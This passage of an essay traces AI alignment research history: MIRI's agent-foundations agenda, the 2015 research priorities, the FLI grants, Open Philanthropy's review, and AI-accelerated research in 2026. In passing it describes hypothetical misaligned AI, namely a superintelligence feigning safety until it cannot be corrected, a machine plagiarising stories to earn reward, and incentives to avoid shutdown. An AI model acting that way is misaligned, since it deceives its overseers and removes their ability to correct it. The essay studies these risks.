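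A homeowner might insure against either risk, but one who learned the house had a 9% chance of burning down would rewire it before moving in. Insurance is also an odd comparison for MIRI's problems because it pays out after the fire, while corrigibility research is of little use once a system resists correction.

Russell and his co-authors can fairly reply that they were asking for only a modest investment, which even someone who thought a very capable machine would probably be harmless could support. MIRI's premise about "most goals" is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't give the probability that a machine will be dangerous. Builders don't choose goals at random, so a machine could be safe even if most possible goals are dangerous. Soares and Fallenstein would answer that builders can't write down the goals they have in mind, and may end up with a system that pursues something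 else. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show how likely a dangerous machine is.

Since 2015, the chance of building such systems has become much harder to dismiss. In their revision, Soares and Fallenstein had to explain why anyone should start work if smarter-than-human AI was "likely to be decades away". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating current progress gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. People still disagree about what such a system would do by default.

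The same difference explains how the two groups use the warning that society will reject unsafe agents. The warning comes from Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), which takes up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not harm people, even if they order it to. One of the paper's examples is a robot that repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Another is a program that deletes irreplaceable files to bring disk use below 90%.

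Weld and Etzioni's remedy is to give the agent constraints that outrank its orders, such as never deleting a file that has no backup on tape. Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against every constraint. If it is about to delete a paper that isn't on tape, it must copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it should refuse the order. The method keeps the agent within its constraints, but this assumes that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely and that nothing else changes it.

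In the vocabulary of the 2015 priorities, the constraints are the requirement ψ and the assumption about the world is φ. Weld and Etzioni list both as open problems, asking whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm and how to drop the assumptions of complete information and a static world. The distinction between verification and validity therefore fits their work well. Their warning also suits the purpose of Russell and his co-authors, because companies have a commercial reason to pay for safety if people refuse to use unsafe agents.

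Soares and Fallenstein borrow Weld and Etzioni's phrase "call to arms" but worry that society will fail to reject unsafe systems. People can see the failures in both of Weld and Etzioni's 1994 examples, because drivers will find the tar and the user will notice the missing files. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might have reason to look safe until its makers could no longer correct it, in which case nobody would know to reject it. This also supports MIRI's preference for uncrowded problems. Companies will pay for much of the necessary research if customers reliably punish unsafe products, but if customers can't tell which products are unsafe, somebody has to do the work without waiting for demand.

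The agenda also describes a danger that fits none of the four categories. Soares and Fallenstein warn that people with total control over a superintelligent system would have unprecedented power, which they call a moral hazard "of extraordinary proportions". An authorised person who used an obedient machine to dominate everyone else would violate neither security nor control as the 2015 priorities define them. Soares and Fallenstein mention the danger only briefly and leave the philosophical questions aside, so MIRI had no research problem here for Russell and his co-authors to adopt.

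### The case for leaving the arguments out

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had good reasons to be brief. They were writing for many readers who had no view on superintelligence, and anyone who rejected one step of MIRI's argument might have rejected the problems too. Russell and his co-authors also say that their examples are not exhaustive, so they did not necessarily reject the arguments they left out.

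Russell and his co-authors also consider more kinds of machine than MIRI, whose problems are about agents that pursue goals. In discussing long-term verification, they ask for a theory that would also cover "satisficing" agents, which settle for a good enough result, and systems that are hard to describe as agents at all, such as powerful prediction systems and theorem-provers. This was sensible in 2015, when nobody knew what kind of system would be most capable. A list that assumed goal-directed agents would have been less useful to researchers who pictured AI differently.

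Finally, the paper leaves readers free to disagree with MIRI. It recommends research that could "extend or critique" the approaches begun by MIRI and similar groups. Someone who thinks the chess analogy is mistaken can still work on logical uncertainty as a problem in the theory of reasoning. But the paper gives that person no way to decide whether logical uncertainty is more urgent than, say, detecting software flaws, since it presents both as worthwhile examples.

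### Delegating the work to machines

The most important omission now is the argument about delegation. Soares and Fallenstein expected machines to do much of the research leading to superintelligence, so they wanted people to concentrate on work that machines couldn't safely do. They had three reasons for thinking that alignment was such work.

The first reason not to hand these problems to machines was trust, as with corrigibility. The second was that an agent with almost any goal has a motive to improve its vision and grasp of language, because they help it model the world and act in it, but has no such motive to make itself easier to correct. The third was that people must understand a task before they can hand it over. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better and better approximations to the ideal way of updating beliefs. Before probability theory existed, the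 request would have been to "find good ways to update probabilities", and nobody could have judged the answer.

Soares and Fallenstein also considered a shortcut, in which people would build a system that made good enough decisions, confine it to subjects where they trusted it, and let it work out a better decision theory. They argued that people did not know enough even for this. To be confident in the result, people would need to understand the obstacles well, even without the full solution.

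Machines now do a great deal of AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

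Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, treats progress as the product of computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these count equally, a two- to threefold improvement in methods takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that it would take about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

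Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which is roughly what Soares and Fallenstein's third reason would suggest. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents independently finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The pattern isn't perfect, because such coding tasks can be difficult for machines even when it is fairly clear what counts as success.

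A study of how scientists use ChatGPT shows more directly who chooses the questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists typically supplied the idea when developing a specific research question and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, but they often asked the AI what to investigate when exploring new directions. The study describes how scientists divide the work today and doesn't establish what machines can't do.

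Some researchers think people should keep this part of the work whatever machines can do. Torres (2026), in *No. 033*, reports Heidari and Mohseni's view that a research task can be delegated to AI only if the scientific community can still explain and contest the results and accountable people decide which questions matter. Their concern resembles MIRI's but does not depend on the machine having a reason to deceive.

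The argument from trust is too strong for problems whose solutions people can check. In the revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein say that people can't safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive them. But if a researcher has stated a theorem precisely, a small proof checker can confirm a proof of it, whatever the motives of the machine that wrote it. A machine could therefore have proved the main theorem of logical induction once people had the criterion, though no checker could have confirmed that the criterion was the right one. Corrigibility still lacks a satisfactory definition for a machine to work from.

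This unevenness could make MIRI's problems more urgent. Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away at the old pace of research, and people need eight years to find the missing definitions. If AI doubles the pace of work on capability but doesn't help with the definitions, dangerous systems arrive after five years and people find the definitions three years too late. AI may well help with definitions too, since scientists already ask it for research ideas, but people would have to judge its suggestions with the same incomplete understanding that made them want help.

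## What became of the problems after 2015

People can judge a machine's ideas about corrigibility or logical uncertainty only if some people have worked on those problems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had put the problems under headings that computer scientists already knew, which might have drawn more researchers to them. The first test of whether it did came within months, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded research grants based on the priorities.

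### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed verification, validity, security and control first among the example topics in its grant call. It promised to prioritize research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities", which suited MIRI's problems well. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July 2015. The award amounts in FLI's annual report add up to $6,704,830, but FLI's stated totals range from $7.1 million in that report to $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

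Eight of the projects addressed problems in the 2014 agenda or closely related ones. The Future of Life Institute didn't sort its awards by heading, so the categories in the table are based on the summaries in its *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Lead researcher | Amount | Problem | Closest 2015 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Corrigibility, embedded agents, cooperation, ontology identification | Control and validity |
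| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Trusting a modified successor | Verification |
| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA (a Swiss AI lab) | $196,650 | Self-modification without proofs | Verification, by testing |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Learning human values with limited computing power | Validity |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring what people want from their imperfect choices | Validity |
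| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | $20,000 | Learning concepts as people do | Validity |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Acting as a human operator would have | Control |
| Seth Herd, Colorado | $98,400 | Whether a brain-like system's goals and concepts drift as it learns | Validity |

On a strict count, only Fallenstein and Kumar had projects on agent foundations, and they received $286,750, or 4.3% of the total. All eight projects received $1,221,739, or 18.2%, which is less than the $1.5 million FLI gave to a single centre for AI strategy under Nick Bostrom.

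Kumar's project is the best test of the verification heading. As a PhD student in formal methods, he proposed building toy agents that used the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, and he hoped to interest other people who worked on theorem provers. *Formal Methods for Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar, 2017) uses MIRI's name for the subject, Vingean reflection, and extends it from an AI's successors to other powerful agents the AI may have to rely on.

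But Kumar was already working with MIRI, so the heading did not create the collaboration that the grant funded. He and Fallenstein presented a paper at a theorem-proving conference in August 2015, just before the grants were due to start on 1 September. They showed how to make HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, accept a statement once given a proof that the statement was provable. This required assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist. Kumar also attended a workshop on self-reference and formal verification that MIRI hosted in April 2016, according to *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016).

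Steunebrink's lab offers better evidence that other computer scientists had noticed the obstacle, though they used it to argue against MIRI's approach. He argued in his proposal that proof-based systems lose trust in their future selves because of Löb's theorem, that their proofs rest on idealised assumptions, and that finding a provably good modification takes enormous foresight or an impossibly long search. He wanted machines to make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that worked well in practice. This avoids the theorem but gives little protection against a change that looks good in every test and does harm later.

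Value learning did much better. Russell received the largest of the ordinary project grants for a plan that combined a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning with his older interest in how machines should use limited thinking time. Evans wanted to relax the assumption that people choose well. In his summary's example, people often pick worse routes than Google Maps does because they can't compare as many, so a machine shouldn't conclude that they prefer the slower road.

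The headings had more effect on ordinary computer science. Long Ouyang, who received $99,750, described his project as a way to make programs' behaviour "valid". He wanted to improve systems that write a program from a few examples of what the user wants. Asked for a word that starts with the letter *a*, such a system might return just "a", which meets the requirement but is useless. André Platzer received $200,000 to extend a verification tool he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Benjamin Rubinstein received $98,532 to test the security of machine-learning systems. These projects addressed the short-term priorities under the same headings, on which researchers could do useful work without dealing with MIRI's harder cases.

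The awards do not show how many people applied to work on MIRI's problems, because FLI kept the rejected proposals private. The funding terms may also have discouraged some applicants. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

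Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants a year and a half later. By FLI's count, the researchers had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought nine projects were promising and would probably not have happened otherwise, and that a further four were especially likely to help the field grow. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy's staff had also become more worried about researchers who relabelled their existing work as safety research without changing it. Familiar headings make this easier, since someone who already verifies software can apply under "verification" without changing much.

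### MIRI's view of its influence

MIRI was pleased with the priorities. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that the priorities paper "cites MIRI's past work extensively", and its *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) makes the stronger claim that the paper "draws heavily on MIRI's work". Both were addressed to donors, but the paper's citations support their claims. One reader counted 95 references in the draft, including six reports that MIRI had published only on its own website and five other works by its staff or associates.

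MIRI also says it compiled the technical agenda in preparation for the Puerto Rico conference. Its researchers were therefore writing partly for the people who later borrowed from their work, so the two documents were more closely connected than their dates suggest.

MIRI counted $300,000 in direct grants from FLI, combining Fallenstein's $250,000 with $49,310 for Katja Grace's AI Impacts. AI Impacts studies when advanced AI might arrive and has little to do with the agenda. In the summer of 2015, Russell and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, became research advisers to MIRI. MIRI dated the change in AI researchers' attitudes to the conference, and traced some of its momentum to much older discussions at summits and on blogs. It did not single out the four headings as a cause.

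### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI, its staff asked MIRI for five notable results from the previous 18 months, preferring work by newer researchers. All five were in highly reliable agent design. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the HOL prover.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each result except logical induction. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey had co-written the priorities and helped FLI run its grant programme before he joined Open Philanthropy. He spent about 100 hours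 trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer.

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Taken together, it was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was the HOL paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find anyone with the right background to assess that paper, so even the part of the agenda closest to verification had a small audience.

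The advisers also generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Dewey and his colleagues concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research they might support, though they were less sure of the second conclusion.

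Dewey and his colleagues gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that they had considered. They thought they might be wrong, and that if they were, it would be very valuable to have supported research that few others would fund. They noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic adviser. They also credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem (the problem of giving machines goals that match people's) in depth as early as 2001.

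MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its researchers had made progress. This may be true, but MIRI would then have expected the same reviews if the work had been weak, so the prediction doesn't help much in judging whether it was.

There are two better reasons for caution, though neither answers the objection about deep learning. First, the verdict on progress came before most reviewers could see MIRI's best result, logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published later in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, partly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed that result favourably. Second, all four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a rival agenda of safety problems that researchers could study with existing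 machine-learning methods. They knew the subject well, but they had already chosen another way to work on it.

The staff who wrote up the grant also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment. They thought some researchers avoided the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI. They gave no figures. If they were right, the 2015 headings helped, because a researcher could work on validity without using MIRI's vocabulary or adopting its views.

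### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's answer

By 2017 Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and he set out his views on highly reliable agent design, which he did not consider final. He doubted that a theory of such design would apply to the AI systems people were likely to build. The approach had won few advocates among AI researchers, and he thought machines that learn to reason from people were a more promising subject. But he thought well of MIRI's staff and their record of seeing problems early.

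Dewey had not changed his mind as much as it might seem. In 2015 he, Russell and Tegmark had offered MIRI's problems as worthwhile examples without ranking them. A funder has to rank problems, and a problem can be worth listing without being among the best uses of money. His objection about AI researchers is also evidence that the headings did not work as an introduction, since otherwise more researchers should have been arguing for these problems two years later.

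MIRI answered the first doubt by saying that its theory didn't depend on how engineers built the system. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor explained that the agent-foundations problems apply to machine learning and also to other possible designs. Her example was logical uncertainty, which any reasoner will sometimes face, whether or not it is a neural network. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* announced a longer account by Taylor of the reasons for the work, after another post about why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research.

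Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call highly reliable agent designs one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches in the field. One difficulty is that supporters can mean two things by success. They may hope for an exact theory that engineers can use to build an agent they understand, or only to become less confused about reasoning and decisions, so that they can better predict, explain and fix faults in machines that other people build.

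Dewey's doubt about application is a strong objection to the first hope, because developers train today's systems rather than derive them from a theory of rational agents. It is a weaker objection to the second, because someone might use logical induction to understand how a trained model estimates an answer it can't calculate, though they would still have to show that the model's behaviour resembled the theory.

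### Machine learning and embedded agency

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would work on a new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, while the other half continued with agent foundations. Taylor, who led the new work, worked from the assumptions that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the time and might arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident in either assumption, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

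The new agenda has eight topics, most of which come from MIRI's older headings of error tolerance and value learning. Ambiguity identification was already in the 2014 agenda. "Generalizable environmental goals" is about giving a machine goals that concern the world rather than its reward signal. Impact measures and mild optimisation are approaches to domesticity, and "averting instrumental incentives" covers incentives such as avoiding shutdown. The list includes none of the four topics under highly reliable agent design.

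Taylor explains ambiguity identification with a method called "Knows What It Knows" learning. A program that has seen only house cats and dogs can't know whether a lion counts as a cat. To decide whether to ask a person, it compares several models that have all done well so far. Suppose three models put the probability that a person would say "cat" at 0.92, 0.95 and 0.30. They differ by more than the program's tolerance of 0.1, so it asks. If the third estimate had been 0.97, it would have answered without asking. The answers it gets let it discard models that do badly. For some simple classes of model, it can be almost sure of never answering too far from the truth while asking only a limited number of questions.

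The guarantee assumes that one of the models is exactly right. Taylor points out that this is unrealistic, because no reasoner can hold a hypothesis detailed enough to describe the universe exactly. The problem of naturalized induction arises from the same difficulty. That the difficulty came up again in a project that was supposed to be about ordinary machine learning is some support for MIRI's claim that its foundational problems apply whatever the design.

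Taylor was trying a weaker assumption. The machine's starting beliefs Q may differ from the right ones P, provided that Q gives every possible rule *f* at least some fixed fraction of its proper weight:

Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*) / *k*

If *k* is 10 and the right weight for a rule is 0.5, the machine must give it at least 0.05. Her early results suggested that a machine could then do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in some settings.

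One of the new topics was *informed oversight*, or how to help a person judge the work of a system that may know more than they do. Suppose a person rewards a machine for good stories. It may be easier for the machine to copy a story than for the person to find the original, so the machine can earn a high score by plagiarism. Under the 2015 headings, this problem would fall under validity if one blames the scoring, or control if one blames the person's ability to supervise.

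In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant regrouped the older problems in *Embedded Agency*. They contrasted an agent that deals with its world from outside, like someone playing a video game, with one that is made of parts of the world it is trying to understand. They sorted the resulting difficulties under four headings, three of which cover most of the problems in the 2014 agenda:

| Problem | Heading in the 2015 priorities | Heading in *Embedded Agency* |
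|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Validity | Decision theory |
| Logical uncertainty | Validity | Embedded world-models |
| Naturalized induction | Validity | Embedded world-models |
| Ontological crises | Absent, except through a citation | Embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection | Verification | Robust delegation |
| Corrigibility | Control | Robust delegation |
| Value learning | Validity | Robust delegation |

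"Robust delegation" reunites three problems that the 2015 priorities had put in separate categories. In each, one agent hands work to another that may be more capable. The first agent needs to trust a successor it can't predict. The successor needs to learn what the first agent wants and accept its corrections without manipulating it. People building an AI are in the same position as an AI building its successor, and Demski and his colleagues also treated trust this way in 2025.

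The grouping makes plain that an advance on trust might help with correction, which a reader of the 2015 priorities would have had to work out alone. But it gives newcomers less guidance than the 2015 grouping did. Computer science has no community of robust-delegation researchers, so a newcomer who knows about program verification can't tell from the heading where that knowledge would be useful.

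Demski and Garrabrant's fourth heading, subsystem alignment, covers the danger that parts of an agent will pursue goals of their own. Neither the 2014 agenda nor the 2015 priorities has a heading for it. By 2017 Soares regarded a version of it as the most important part of the alignment problem. Engineers can train a system on one goal and get a system that pursues another, so he wanted designs that people could inspect to see which goal the system pursues. Training plays a much larger part in this problem than in the older ones, and deep learning made the problem more pressing.

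### The headings and other causes

The effect of the headings is hard to separate from that of other influences that arrived at the same time, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the conference, the open letter and Elon Musk's funding. There is no comparison case in which the same problems were published with the same backing under MIRI's names. The best available evidence of the headings' effect is that some of the problems did much better than others.

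Value learning attracted researchers outside MIRI, but Russell, who co-wrote the priorities and won a grant, had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998. The shutdown problem also attracted some outside researchers. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong wrote a paper about reinforcement learners that people can safely interrupt, and Russell's group produced the off-switch game. Even so, in April 2017 Soares could name only Orseau and Armstrong's paper and MIRI's own, adding that there was "not a lot more". His list would have been short even with the off-switch game, which he left out.

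In both cases outsiders had a standard method, reinforcement learning or inverse reinforcement learning, that they could apply immediately. Vingean reflection had the most established heading and a large community of experts behind it, yet the only award for work on its proofs went to Kumar. This suggests a familiar method mattered more than a familiar heading. Logical uncertainty and counterfactuals had no obvious method or informative heading, and MIRI's researchers continued to do most of the work on them.

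Deep learning then changed which methods were familiar to researchers. In 2015, many of FLI's grant winners worked on planning, logic and verification. A year later, the advisers who judged MIRI thought safety research would do best when closely tied to the most advanced machine learning, and MIRI had moved half its team in that direction. The change helped problems that researchers could test on trained models, whatever heading they were under. The foundational problems would probably have lost ground even if Russell and his co-authors had described them perfectly.

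The priorities and the grants may also have influenced research policy more widely. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language like that of FLI's call in one of the foundation's own calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that FLI's programme had made safety research look more legitimate, though they couldn't say by how much. The Future of Life Institute (2018) described its second round of grants as narrower, concentrating on strategy and the safety of artificial general intelligence, so the long-term priorities no longer shared a programme with work on jobs and self-driving cars.

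### People and money in 2025 and 2026

MIRI had urged people to start early on the theory, but it no longer puts this research first. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical work, because it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time. It had come to think that governments needed to secure more time for that research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

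The work continues in smaller, more scattered places. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $37,000 and $166,000 for technical research by the Agent Foundations Field Network. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The two grants total $203,000, less than FLI awarded Fallenstein's project in 2015. The network will have other income, and Fallenstein's grant covered up to three years, but the sums are small for a field that now includes some of the world's richest companies.

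Several recent results on these problems came from people the 2015 headings were meant to reach, though not all of them came to the problems through those headings. Amin came to self-modifying programs from programming-language research, and Mercier and colleagues came to logical uncertainty from a debate in the philosophy of probability. Thornley and Thorstad argue about shutdown as philosophers. Levine wrote his survey to interest other mathematicians.

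Governments now fund alignment research too. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, while FLI had about 300 applicants in 2015. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, including projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. A mathematician who wants to work on alignment can now apply to this government programme, and no longer has to join MIRI or present the work as software verification.
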